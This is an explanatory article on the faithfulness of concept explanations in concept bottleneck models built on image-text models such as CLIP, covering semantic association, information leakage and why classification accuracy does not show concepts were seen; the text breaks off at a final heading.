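# Are the concepts in an explanation visible in the image? Faithfulness of concept explanations built on image-text models

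## What does a concept explanation claim about an image?

A concept explanation explains a model's output with a list of human-readable concepts, each with a score or a weight. Most of this work concerns image classifiers. For example, a classifier assigns a photograph to a species or an x-ray to a grade of disease, and lists a few phrases beside the label that a person can compare with the image. The phrases usually come from a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a classifier that first scores a set of concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than a hundred works on these models, including two from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

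The first of these models learned their concepts from human labels. Many recent ones take concept names from a language model and concept scores from an image-text model trained on web data, which makes it less clear that a named concept is visible in the image.

Suppose a classifier assigns a species to a photograph of a bird and gives the explanation "hooked beak, yellow belly, lives near water". "Hooked beak" is true of the photograph only if the beak is in the frame and turned so that its hooked tip shows. "Yellow belly" is true of it only if the belly faces the camera and is yellow. If the photographer stood behind the bird, its belly may well be yellow, but the photograph does not show it. "Lives near water" describes the habits of a species, so nothing in the photograph can make it true. A pond in the background is evidence that this bird was near water at that moment, but the description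 would apply equally to a bird of the same species photographed in a car park.

The pixels that show a concept in a particular image are its visual evidence. A concept score is the number a model assigns to a concept for one image, and it is faithful to the image if it depends on whether the concept is visible there. The score may instead depend on a semantic association, a learned link between the concept and a class or setting that holds whether or not the concept is visible. *Finer* (2024), a study of fine-grained recognition, prompts a language model to separate the two. The prompt defines "required" attributes as external and visually distinguishable, and "likely" attributes as ones that may or may not be visible. In its example, a Bengal tiger's stripes are required and its wooded habitat is only likely.

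### From pixels to a class name

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older two-stage design and gave it its present name. In their bird classifier, a pretrained network called the backbone turns a photograph into features, a long vector of unnamed numbers. A further layer turns the features into 112 concept scores, for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. For each of 200 species, a linear layer then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

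The last step is simple enough to redo by hand. The numbers below are invented, with three concepts and two species.

| Concept | Score | Weight for A | Contribution to A | Weight for B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hooked beak | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| yellow belly | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.60 | −0.4 | −0.80 |
| lives near water | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Total | | | 3.00 | | 1.15 |

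The model predicts species A, with a probability of about 86% if the two totals go through the usual softmax function. The explanation lists "yellow belly" first because it contributes most. If the belly score were 0, the totals would be 1.40 for species A and 1.95 for species B, and the model would predict species B. So the prediction depends on the belly score, but a score of 2.0 has the same effect whether or not the belly is visible.

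This ability to change a score and see the result was a large part of the original appeal. Koh and colleagues describe a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the x-ray, corrects its score, and sees how the predicted severity of arthritis changes.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) computes contributions as in the table, after rescaling each concept to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images. A score of 0 therefore means that the concept is average for the dataset, not that it is absent. The paper's displays mark concepts with negative scores as "NOT". One image of a red-headed woodpecker is shown with "a red head" and with "a rosy breast" marked "NOT". A reader will take the second as an observation about the breast. Knab and colleagues point out that a low score does not distinguish between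 weak evidence that the concept is present, evidence that it is absent, and no information at all. If the breast is out of view, the image gives no information about it.

### Where the scores come from

Four quite different procedures produce concept scores, and they differ in how closely they tie the number to the individual image.

Koh and colleagues used human labels. For knee x-rays, radiologists had graded features such as bone spurs image by image, although most of these labels are zeros assumed for participants whom the underlying study never assessed for those features. For birds, crowdworkers had marked the attributes of each photograph, but the marks were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got black wings. The resulting labels describe the species rather than the photograph,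 so a yellow-bellied bird photographed from behind is still labelled "yellow belly". The dataset also records which parts are visible in each picture, but Koh and colleagues used that record only when correcting scores at test time, never in training. They call the vote an approximation and name occlusion, sex and age as exceptions to it. The approximation is probably good for most purposes, but when the question is what a photograph shows, it means that a model can learn the semantic association from human labels, with no language model involved.

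Using a separate labelled dataset removes the need to annotate the training images. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) started from a trained network and took 50 pairs of images per concept, examples with the concept and examples without it, usually from a different dataset. They fitted a linear boundary between the two groups in the network's feature space. The vector *c* perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept, and a new image's score is the projection of its features *f(x)* onto that vector, ⟨*f(x)*, *c*⟩ / ‖*c*‖². For skin lesions, they learned eight clinical concepts from one collection of images and applied them to another. The vector can also reflect any other difference that separates the two groups of examples.

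A contrastive image-text model can score a concept without example images. Developers train such models, of which CLIP is the standard example, to place matching images and captions close together in one vector space. A concept's score is the similarity between the vector for the image and the vector for the phrase that names the concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer phrase vectors as a second way to obtain their concept vectors, and *Language in a Bottle* (2022) applies its linear layer directly to the similarities. Oikarinen and colleagues instead compute the CLIP similarity between every training image and every phrase, then train a layer on top of any backbone so that each output rises and falls with the CLIP values for one phrase. They drop a concept if the match on validation images is below 0.45, where the maximum is 1. Their method is "label-free" in the sense that it needs no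 human labels. It uses the CLIP values as labels instead, so the 0.45 threshold applies to agreement with CLIP, which is not the same as agreement with the picture.

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, do without a trained layer altogether. They give each class *c* a set of descriptors *D(c)* and score an image *x* by the average

*s(c, x)* = (1 / |*D(c)*|) Σ *φ(d, x)*, summed over the descriptors *d* in *D(c)*,

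where *φ* is the CLIP similarity between descriptor and image. The class with the highest average wins, and the descriptors with high similarity serve as the explanation.

The remaining procedure is to ask another model a yes/no question about each image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) lists one design that takes these yes/no labels from the object detector Grounding DINO, and a simple baseline that takes them from LLaVA, a multimodal language model (one that accepts images and answers in text). *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) prompts the detector OWLv2 on each training image with the concepts written for that image's class.

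### Concept lists written from class names

Each score in a concept explanation is attached to a named concept. Knab and colleagues call the choice of names and meanings "concept semantics" and the link from names to patterns in the data "concept grounding". They note that earlier work mostly left this difference implicit. The difference is clearest when a language model writes the concept set, the list of concepts that the classifier may name.

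Menon and Vondrick prompt GPT-3 with the question "What are useful features for distinguishing a {category name} in a photo?", fill in the class name, and use the resulting list unedited. GPT-3 receives no image. They expect this to work because people write about how things they have seen look, so text contains a great deal of secondhand visual knowledge. That seems right, and most of the lists are sensible, but the knowledge is about the typical member of a class. For "wedding", most of the descriptors mentioned a groom in a tuxedo. For "Vespa", which is a scooter in the image dataset, GPT-3 described a wasp, because that is what the word means in Italian. Using the fuller name "Vespa scooter" fixes the error.

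Oikarinen and colleagues use three prompts per class to ask for the most important features for recognising the class, its superclasses, and "the things most commonly seen around a {class}". The last prompt requests associations, and things that commonly surround an object are sometimes missing from an image of it. For the bird dataset, they used only the prompt about important features. They then filter out phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close to a class name or to one another, and phrases that CLIP does not match strongly to any images in the dataset.

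That last filter comes closest to testing whether a concept is visible, but it uses CLIP to check the dataset as a whole. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it deleted "legs" and "long legs" as not present in the data, although the classes include cats, deer, dogs and horses. None of the filters checks whether a concept is visible in a given image.

Larger language models have not changed the procedure much. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) gives GPT-4 the same two requests, for important features and for things commonly seen around the class. In *Language in a Bottle*, GPT-3 proposes candidate concepts for each class, and a selection step keeps those that discriminate well and differ from one another. GPT-3 also suggests the weights from which the linear layer starts training. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large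 Vision-Language Models* (2025) starts from images instead. A multimodal language model describes ten representative images of each class, and a language model merges the descriptions into one. This should prevent mistakes like the wasp, but the result is still a description of the class, written before the model receives the image to be classified.

### Three failures

A named concept can fail to match the picture in three ways, which call for different checks.

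*The concept cannot be seen in any image.* "Lives near water" is an example. Menon and Vondrick found that GPT-3 gave "jackfruit" descriptors for taste and smell even though the prompt asked about a photo. *Weighted Multi-Prompt Learning with Description-free Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) notes that the descriptor "fried in a pan" is difficult to verify visually. Oikarinen and colleagues include "good acoustics" among the concepts they plot for randomly chosen scene classes. CLIP returns a similarity score for any phrase, so these concepts get scores too, but the scores must reflect something other than the concept. Reading through the concept set catches most of them.

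A concept can be visible in general but not in a particular image, such as the yellow belly of a bird photographed from behind. When a model reports a concept as present although the image does not show it, the error is called a concept hallucination. Debole and colleagues give an example from celebrity portraits, where a model wrongly reports a necktie and uses it to tell men from women. This error can occur even when the concept set is sound, so detecting it requires checking the individual image.

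*The concept is present, but the score depends on something else.* Knab and colleagues give the example of an encoder that connects "outdoors" with grass, because outdoor scenes often include grass. A photograph of a meadow correctly gets a high score for "outdoors", so a person checking that image will find nothing wrong. The fault appears only when images are compared, because a photograph of a paved square outdoors should also score high but may not. Leakage, where concept scores carry information about the class that is not part of the concept's meaning, can produce the same pattern.

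Menon and Vondrick's method is open to this last failure because it embeds each descriptor together with its class name, as in "lion, which has tawny or golden fur". They have a good reason to include the class name, since a long tail on a mouse is shorter than a short tail on an elephant. They say that a descriptor scores lower when an image of the class does not show it. But the whole phrase gets one score, which can rise because the image shows the fur or because it shows a lion. Two of the ten images that best matched this phrase were of Chow Chows, a breed of dog with fur of that colour.

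Detecting such a fault requires comparing images in which the concept appears without the things that usually accompany it, or those things appear without the concept. Knab and colleagues found that no standard protocol for testing grounding had emerged by 2026.

### Faithful to the image, faithful to the decision

An explanation is faithful to the decision if it identifies what the model used to reach its output. It can be faithful to the decision without being faithful to the image, and vice versa.

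Oikarinen and colleagues report an example of the first combination. Their model labelled a photograph of a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a type of hat, and the concept "a hat" had an incorrect score of 2.70. When they changed only that score, setting it to 0, the prediction became "strainer". An explanation that named the hat was therefore correct about the decision, even though the image showed no hat.

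The reverse can happen in the multitask networks that Koh and colleagues trained for comparison, which predict concepts and species side by side from shared features. Such a network could predict the belly correctly in every photograph, but its species prediction does not use the concept prediction, so overwriting the concept leaves the species prediction unchanged. There is some incentive to build these networks, because they misclassified 16.2% of the test birds, against 19.9% for the best bottleneck model. Linear probes, which read concepts out of the features of a finished classifier, have the same limitation. Koh and colleagues remark that even when a probe indicates a narrow joint space, it is hard to test whether this affects the predicted grade.

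Yuksekgonul and colleagues also have an intermediate design, a hybrid version of their model that adds a second term, computed directly from the backbone's features, to the concept-based total. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, this raises accuracy from 52% to 68%. They report that the extra term changes the prediction only where the concept-based one is wrong. In those cases, though, the listed concepts pointed to a different class, and the final prediction depended on a term that doesn't correspond to any named concept.

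A strict bottleneck rules this out, because every number in the total is assigned to a named concept. But it guarantees only that the prediction uses these numbers. If the score labelled "yellow belly" actually depends on the reeds behind the bird, the contributions still add up correctly, but the reader learns the wrong reason. Overwriting the score would not reveal the error, because this changes the number without changing the image.

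## Why do image-text models score a concept highly when it is not visible?

A contrastive image-text model has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn an image and a text into vectors with the same number of entries. The model rescales both vectors to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. This sum is the dot product, which for vectors of length 1 equals their cosine similarity. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

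Developers train these models on pairs of images and texts from the web, 400 million pairs in the case of the original CLIP. Each training step takes a batch of *n* pairs. For an image with vector *v*ᵢ, the model turns its similarities to all *n* text vectors *t* into probabilities,

*p*ᵢⱼ = exp(*v*ᵢ·*t*ⱼ / *τ*) / Σₖ exp(*v*ᵢ·*t*ₖ / *τ*),

and the loss is −log *p*ᵢᵢ, which falls as the image's own text gains probability at the expense of the others. CLIP adds the same loss with images and texts swapped. The temperature *τ* determines how much small differences count. At CLIP's usual value of 0.01, a text whose similarity is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times its probability. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives the same formula for classification, with phrases such as "an image of a [class name]" in place of the captions.

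Any words that help match a text with its own image lower the contrastive loss, whether or not they describe something visible. For example, a photograph of a heron on a lawn might have the caption "grey heron, common on lakes and rivers". If the other images in the batch show a kitchen, a football match and a car, the words about lakes help identify the heron photograph, although it shows no water. After training on many such pairs, the model places images of herons close to texts about water, so "lives near water" gets a high score even for a heron in a car park.

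In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024), Zur, Kreiss and colleagues distinguish descriptions, which replace an image for someone who cannot see it, from captions, which add information to it. For one photograph of Jimi Hendrix, the description mentions black and white film and an electric guitar, while the caption gives his name, a venue and a date. On a dataset of 96,918 images with both kinds of text, CLIP scored the description higher only 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. In an experiment described in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), participants rated descriptions as more useful for imagining an image, and captions as more useful for learning things the image does not show. After Zur and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on both kinds of text, it scored descriptions higher about 90% of the time. So a model of this type can learn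 the distinction, but its original training does not reward it for doing so.

### What captions leave out

Captions also omit most of what an image shows. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that this omission makes the main object dominate the image vector. The image encoder has no access to the caption, so it lowers the loss most by encoding what captions are likely to mention, usually the object and only a few of its attributes.

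They tested this on synthetic images of handwritten digits that varied in properties such as colour and thickness. They trained five models, each with a different property that every caption mentioned, and each model's vectors became biased towards that property. The bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention something when the image shows it. For example, few people who photograph a yellow-bellied bird write about its belly. Overall word frequency does not explain the bias, because attribute words are more common than object words in LAION-2B, a large web dataset.

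Their survey of 98 existing models complicates this account. Most were biased towards objects, but those trained on large datasets were less so, and the size of the bias did not predict how well a model recognised attributes. Models that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at recognising attributes, so a strong signal for the class does not imply a weak signal for its parts.

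Captions are even less informative about what is missing. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched training captions for negations and checked samples by hand. They estimate that only about 0.1% of LAION-2B captions contain a negation that describes the image. They draw on linguistics to explain that people leave out what is obvious or irrelevant, so nobody mentions that a picture of a dog and a cat contains no parrots. People are similarly unlikely to write "belly not visible" under a photograph of a bird. Training data therefore probably contains very few examples that could teach a model to give a hidden part a low score.

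### How a large class term hides a missing part

In a toy model of this effect, the score for "yellow belly" is the sum of a class term, which depends on how strongly the phrase is associated with the species, and an evidence term, which depends on whether a yellow belly is visible in the image. The invented numbers below are for two species that both have yellow bellies, but people write about the belly of species A much more often.

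| Photograph | Class term | Evidence term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, belly in view | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Species A, from behind | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Species B, belly in view | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Species B, from behind | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

At a threshold of 0.22, a yellow belly counts as present in the photograph of species A from behind and as absent in the photograph of species B where it is plainly visible. No other threshold classifies all four photographs correctly either. The evidence term (0.03) is smaller than the difference between the class terms (0.07), so the highest score with the belly hidden exceeds the lowest score with it visible. Rescaling the concept's scores to a mean of 0, as Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models do, doesn't help, because it leaves the order of the four scores unchanged.

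A within-class test, which compares two photographs of the same species, does help. The class term cancels, and the remaining difference of 0.03 is the effect of the visible belly.

The additive form would be exact if the image vector were the sum of a component for the species and a component for the belly, because its dot product with the text vector would then split into these two terms. Real encoders do not separate the components so neatly, and evidence from elsewhere in the picture can also raise a score. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) describes an image that contains a banana and some black-and-white portraits. Given the prompt "The color of the banana is", CLIP ranked "black" above "yellow". In about 50 of 100 randomly sampled colour mistakes, the model matched the colour of one thing in the image to another.

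### Early evidence on visual attributes

*Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* (Yun, Bhalla and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP's attribute scores correspond to the attributes they are named after. The researchers scored photographs of 200 bird species against prompts such as "a photo of bird whose bill shape is needle", and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores. It was right 52.6% of the time. They then kept the classifier's weights but replaced the scores with the true attributes of each species. If the scores had tracked the named attributes, the classifier should have done at least as well with the true values. Its accuracy fell to 8.0%, while a classifier trained on the true attributes reached 98.0%. Two other image-text models, ViLT and ALBEF, showed the same pattern.

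Some of this fall may come from the change of scale, since the true attributes are zeros and ones and CLIP's similarities are not. But the weights support the same conclusion. When Yun and colleagues compared the largest weights for each species with its true attributes, 37.6% of the attributes matched, and no species matched on all of them. The size of the body part made little difference. For example, the match was better for nape colour than for wing colour, although wings are larger.

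The result was different for simpler concepts. On a dataset of objects in various states, such as "ripe apple", substituting the true values improved the classifier trained on CLIP's scores, though it still performed far worse than one trained on true values. The scores for "ripe" and "apple" apparently matched their concepts more closely than the score for a needle-shaped bill did. All of these tests used attributes of the class as the truth, so they could not show whether a score was right for an individual photograph.

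### Extract and Explore

Yun and colleagues chose the attributes in advance. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, instead searched for whatever text an image-text model scores highly. Their method, Extract and Explore, starts with 25 questions about each class, which the language model Mistral-7B answers with short descriptions. A description *d* of class *c* earns the reward

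*R(d)* = (1 / |*D*|) Σ *k* cos(*Φ*_I(*x*), *Φ*_T(*d*)) − *β* KL, summed over the images *x* in *D*,

where *D* is a set of up to 256 images of the class, *Φ*_I and *Φ*_T are the image and text encoders under study, and *k* and *β* are constants. The KL term measures how far the tuned language model has moved from the original, and subtracting it keeps the text readable. Reinforcement learning then adjusts Mistral so that its descriptions earn more reward.

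ChatGPT sorted the resulting descriptions in two steps. It first set aside uninformative ones, which add nothing to the class name, such as "click to enlarge photo of the cat". It then divided the rest by whether they mention the class's appearance. For example, "The bobolink is a North American bird" is informative but non-visual. The researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with ChatGPT 86% of the time on the first step and 88% on the second.

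They ran the procedure for each of seven models on each of six datasets, and analysed the 33 of these 42 runs in which the new descriptions classified images more accurately than 80 generic templates. For CLIP on flowers, 45% of the descriptions were uninformative, and 64% of the informative ones were non-visual. The next table shows the percentage of informative descriptions that were non-visual in the 19 runs where the informative descriptions improved accuracy by themselves.

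| Model | Flowers | Pets | Dogs | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64% | 45% | 67% | 36% | 90% | – |
| ALIGN | 44% | 44% | 44% | 81% | 90% | 91% |
| CLIPA | 41% | 35% | 40% | 61% | – | – |
| MetaCLIP | – | 43% | 55% | – | – | – |
| EVA | – | – | 69% | – | – | – |
| SigLIP | 33% | – | – | – | – | – |

DFN, the seventh model, had no run that qualified. The percentages vary widely, even for the same model, and partly reflect what Mistral tends to write in answer to the 25 questions, so accuracy is better evidence. On flowers, CLIP reached 73.5% with only the non-visual descriptions, 66.9% with only the visual ones, and 63.3% with the generic templates. Among the 15 runs with enough visual descriptions for this comparison, accuracy was more than a point higher with the non-visual descriptions in seven and with the visual ones in four. The difference was smaller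 in the other four. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues conclude that non-visual text was the main factor or a significant one in 15 of the 19 runs.

Stock phrases mattered too. In 26 of the 33 runs, uninformative descriptions accounted for almost all of the gain or contributed considerably to it. The clearest case was SigLIP, whose descriptions of a Chihuahua mentioned large ears and a Mexican origin early in training but had become "Here's a photo of my Chihuahua dog Huey who passed away" by the end. Adding "Click to enlarge." to an ordinary template raised SigLIP's accuracy on dogs from 77.2% to 78.2%, and slightly lowered CLIP's. The researchers hypothesize that this may be because SigLIP's training texts include words that software had read off images.

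The descriptions normally contain the class name, so part of the gain from "The bobolink is a North American bird" may come from rewording the prompt around "bobolink". Even random words can have a similar effect. The definition of "visual" covers only the bird or flower itself, so a habitat counts as non-visual even if the photographs show it in the background.

The main limit of Extract and Explore for judging faithfulness to the image is that its reward is an average. The mean of the similarities between a text and 256 images equals the dot product of the text vector with the mean image vector. A description can therefore earn a high reward by suiting the class on average, and a single bird photographed from behind hardly affects the result. The paper shows that mentioning habitat and origin can bring a text closer to images of a class, but it can't show whether the score for "yellow belly"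 falls when the belly is out of view. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed concepts and not single images, and they recommend that others analyse single images.

### Do newer models behave differently?

There is little direct evidence on recent contrastive models, and some of the newest work still uses old ones. For example, *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of CLIP from 2021. When Gare, Shi and colleagues removed the class name from each prompt built on Menon and Vondrick's generated descriptors, accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes, fell from 59.5% to 15.5%.

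Gare and colleagues infer that the descriptors carry little visual evidence. This seems broadly right but perhaps too strong, since guessing would give only 0.1% accuracy, and a few phrases like "green leaves" could not separate a thousand classes even if every score were perfect. Their strawberry example is stronger evidence. GPT-3's description of a strawberry as a small, red fruit is wrong about the colour of every strawberry in one of their test sets, which consists of colourless line drawings.

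Choosing attributes instead by their similarity to training images, as measured by CLIP, raised accuracy without class names to 19.4% with the same pool of phrases, and to 45.5% with a much larger pool and no limit on the number of phrases. This method can replace "red" with a phrase that suits a drawing, like "heart-shaped". But because CLIP does the choosing, it can still select a phrase that is merely associated with the class.

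Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale helps contrastive models and multimodal language models with spatial relations, counting, negation and order in time, which captions seldom express. Larger models and more data did not produce these abilities, and open models were on average 54 points behind people. Captions that annotators wrote under specific instructions did help. The study did not test habitat or hidden parts, and it excluded colour, which Kamath and colleagues think models can learn because black looks similar on a shoe and a horse. Still, their explanation that collecting more captions will not add what people leave out applies here too.

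Multimodal language models may well differ from contrastive models such as CLIP. *Real Classification by Description* (Baron, Tankel and colleagues, 2024) tested models on photographs of birds, asking them to choose between six descriptions, such as "a bird with red wings" and the same phrase with other colours. CLIP chose correctly 33% of the time, where guessing would give about 17%. GPT-4-vision averaged 72% for colours and 81% for shapes. It is now an old model, and later ones have probably improved on it.

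However, the correct answers came from text about each species, so a model that recognised the bird could answer from memory even if the wing was not in view. GPT-4-vision may have answered this way when it scored highly. CLIP's low score suggests that it associates species with their wing colours fairly loosely, since a firm association with the right colour would have raised its score whether or not the wing was visible.

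### Is context legitimate evidence?

One could argue that it isn't a mistake to score a hidden concept highly. People often infer parts they can't see. A birdwatcher who recognises a species from its back will say that it has a yellow belly, and will usually be right. A model that gives "yellow belly" a high score for the same photograph has arguably learned something true about birds.

The objection is correct about the bird, but an explanation also presents the belly as a reason for the classification. Suppose the back makes species A four times as likely as species B, and that 95% of A and 10% of B have yellow bellies. The probability that this bird's belly is yellow is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 78%, so "probably yellow" is reasonable. A visible yellow belly would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, from 4:1 to 38:1. If the belly is hidden, the odds should stay at 4:1, because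 the guess about its color rests on the same back feathers, and treating it as a further observation would count them twice. Training can adjust the weights of a concept bottleneck model to make the final probability about right, but the explanation will still list the back and the belly as separate reasons when the only evidence in the image is the back.

The difference between inferring a concept from the class and seeing it in the image also matters when an image is unusual. The inference is most reliable for typical members of a class, but a person who checks an explanation is often looking for an exception, such as a bird whose belly is not typical of its species. Only a score based on what is visible can reveal that exception. For image search, inference might be more useful, since someone who types "North American birds" wants pictures of those birds even if nothing else in them shows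 North America. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues accept that non-visual text is not a problem in every application, and leave it to the user to decide.

There is a good case for keeping contextual and abstract concepts in a concept set. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out that methods that find concepts with an object detector cannot capture contextual cues or abstract and relational concepts, which are often critical for high-level understanding. They want experts to be able to define the concepts a task needs. A scene classifier limited to concepts that fit in a bounding box could not use "crowded" or "under construction", even though a person can see both.

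But this argument does not cover "lives near water", which no photograph can show. Rewording it as "water in the background" keeps much of the useful context and makes it possible to check the claim against the image. If a task needs inferred facts, the explanation could list them separately from visible ones. That would require a second measurement, because a single cosine similarity combines association with visual evidence.

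## Why does high classification accuracy not show that the named concepts were seen?

Menon and Vondrick found that CLIP classifies images more accurately when its prompts include descriptors from GPT-3. One explanation is that CLIP detects the described features in the images. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Waffling around for Performance* by replacing the descriptors with random words or characters. In the prompt for a waffle, for example, "foot loud" could replace "a round shape". Averaged over eight datasets, CLIP's accuracy was 57.34% without descriptors, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptors and 58.57% with random text. Two other versions of CLIP were 0.2 and 0.6 points more accurate with the real descriptors than with random text.

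Roth and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy gain to averaging. Every prompt contains the class name plus some variation, so the mean over many prompts is a steadier estimate of the class than any single prompt. They also scored each class by its best-matching descriptor instead of the mean. If CLIP were detecting the described features, this scoring method should have worked about as well, but accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP.

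The content of the descriptors still has some effect. Giving each class another class's descriptors lowered accuracy on the eight datasets to 55.03%, worse than using no descriptors. GPT-3's descriptors also changed more individual predictions than nonsense did. Adding them to prompts that already had random words and a broad category such as "food" raised accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%.

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, separated the two effects by using the class name in only one prompt per class. The other prompts contain only descriptions, such as "crispy brown crust" for apple pie, and nonsense descriptions bring no gain in this setup. Their method then selects up to five descriptions per class that best separate the most likely classes for an image. Compared with GPT-3's original lists, this raised accuracy from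 61.99% to 62.57% on ImageNet and from 51.79% to 53.80% on birds.

So CLIP can make some use of well-chosen descriptions. But the method chooses them by their average CLIP similarity to a few example images of each class, and a description can separate two classes on average even if what it describes isn't visible in a particular image. Ma and colleagues note that the older kind of prompt can perform well even when the images do not show the described property.

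### Leakage

The final layer of a concept bottleneck model can use anything the scores contain, including information about the class that is not part of the concept's meaning. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this leakage formally as

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*),

where *Ĉ*ᵢ is the model's score for concept *i*, *C*ᵢ is the true label for that concept and *Y* is the class. The mutual information *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

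The toy model of the yellow belly from the previous section is an extreme case. Suppose its four kinds of photograph are equally common, and the concept means that a yellow belly is visible. The belly is visible in half of the photographs of each species, so the true label gives 0 bits of information about the species. But the scores were 0.27 and 0.24 for species A, and 0.20 and 0.17 for species B, so a threshold of 0.22 identifies the species every time, which gives 1 bit. A classifier could reach 100% accuracy using only the "yellow belly" score, even though knowing whether the belly is visible doesn't help identify the species.

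A score can also leak information about other concepts. For example, the score for the belly might reveal the shape of the beak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes separate measures for leakage about the class and leakage between concepts.

Leakage is easier when scores are graded numbers, because a decimal number can hold many bits of information and a yes/no label holds at most one. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that computing graded scores projects the image data onto a smaller space while preserving some of its structure. The classifier can use this structure even if the concepts are uninformative.

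Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is easy to miss. Debole and colleagues give the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to predict "male". To measure leakage, they train one linear classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true concept labels, then compare how well they predict the class. If the first classifier does better, the predicted scores must contain something that the true labels do not. In the basketball example, the first would reach 100% and the second 50%. The test is sensible, but it requires true concept labels, which the label-free methods were designed to avoid.

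A concept score can be accurate about the image and still leak extra information to the classifier. For instance, the score for "yellow belly" might be above 0.5 exactly when the belly is visible, while its later decimal places differ between species. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that error-free concept predictions on synthetic images still leaked extra information.

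### Two linear layers make one

Many recent concept bottleneck models have a structure that makes accuracy especially uninformative. Both steps after the backbone are linear. If *f(x)* is the vector of *d* features for an image *x*, *W*_c the matrix that turns it into *K* concept scores (one row per concept) and *W*_f the matrix of class weights, the class totals are

*W*_f (*W*_c *f(x)*) = (*W*_f *W*_c) *f(x)* = *W f(x)*,

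so the whole model is equivalent to one matrix *W* applied directly to the features. Rescaling the scores in between, as Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models do, only adds a constant to each total. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

A small example shows how the names drop out. Suppose an image has two features, *a* and *b*, and the best total for species A is 3*a* + 2*b*. If the score for "hooked beak" is *a* + *b* and the score for "yellow belly" is *a* − *b*, weights of 2.5 and 0.5 give

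2.5(*a* + *b*) + 0.5(*a* − *b*) = 3*a* + 2*b*.

A second model could use two meaningless strings, "qvxel" and "zumpt", as its concepts, with scores of *a* + 2*b* and 2*a*. With a weight of 1 on each, the total is again 3*a* + 2*b*. Both models therefore make the same prediction for every image, even though the first model's explanation names a beak and a belly and the second's contains only meaningless strings.

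This works because there are as many independent scores as features. In general, if *K* is at least *d* and the rows of *W*_c span the feature space, the second layer can reproduce any linear classifier on the features, whatever the rows are called. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, also worked out what happens with fewer concepts. They take a linear classifier with weights *w* and approximate it using *k* concepts whose rows contain random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The expected squared error *E(k)* satisfies

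*E(k)* ≤ *λ*_max (1 − *k*/*d*) ‖*w*‖² if *k* < *d*, and *E(k)* = 0 if *k* ≥ *d*,

where *λ*_max is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. So the bound falls in a straight line as random concepts are added, and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features.

Tapli and colleagues tested this on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One concept set contained the nouns, verbs and adjectives from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "mancipatio", "ecclesiastical" and "emperors". Another contained 2,500 random strings of lowercase letters. Linear models reached more than 85% accuracy with either set. The top concepts in one explanation included "jurisprudentes", "fifth" and "record". The linear model reached about 88% with concepts that GPT-3 had written for these classes, and a linear classifier without any concepts reached 91.3%.

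The condition on the number of concepts helps to explain this. The ResNet-50 backbone produces 2,048 features per image, fewer than the 2,500 random strings or the 4,751 concepts that Tapli and colleagues count in GPT-3's set. Their bird dataset has only 370 concepts for the 512 features of a ResNet-18, so the choice of concepts limits which classifiers the model can express, and the names could make some difference.

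Tapli and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that linear models ignore the concept layer entirely. The prediction still passes through the concept scores, and overwriting a score still changes the total. The training penalty that keeps most weights at zero can also favour one concept set over another, even if both could express the same classifier. The algebra shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the concept names are right, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because a linear model whose concept scores were perfectly faithful to the image would also reduce to a single matrix.

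### Why random concepts preserve the features

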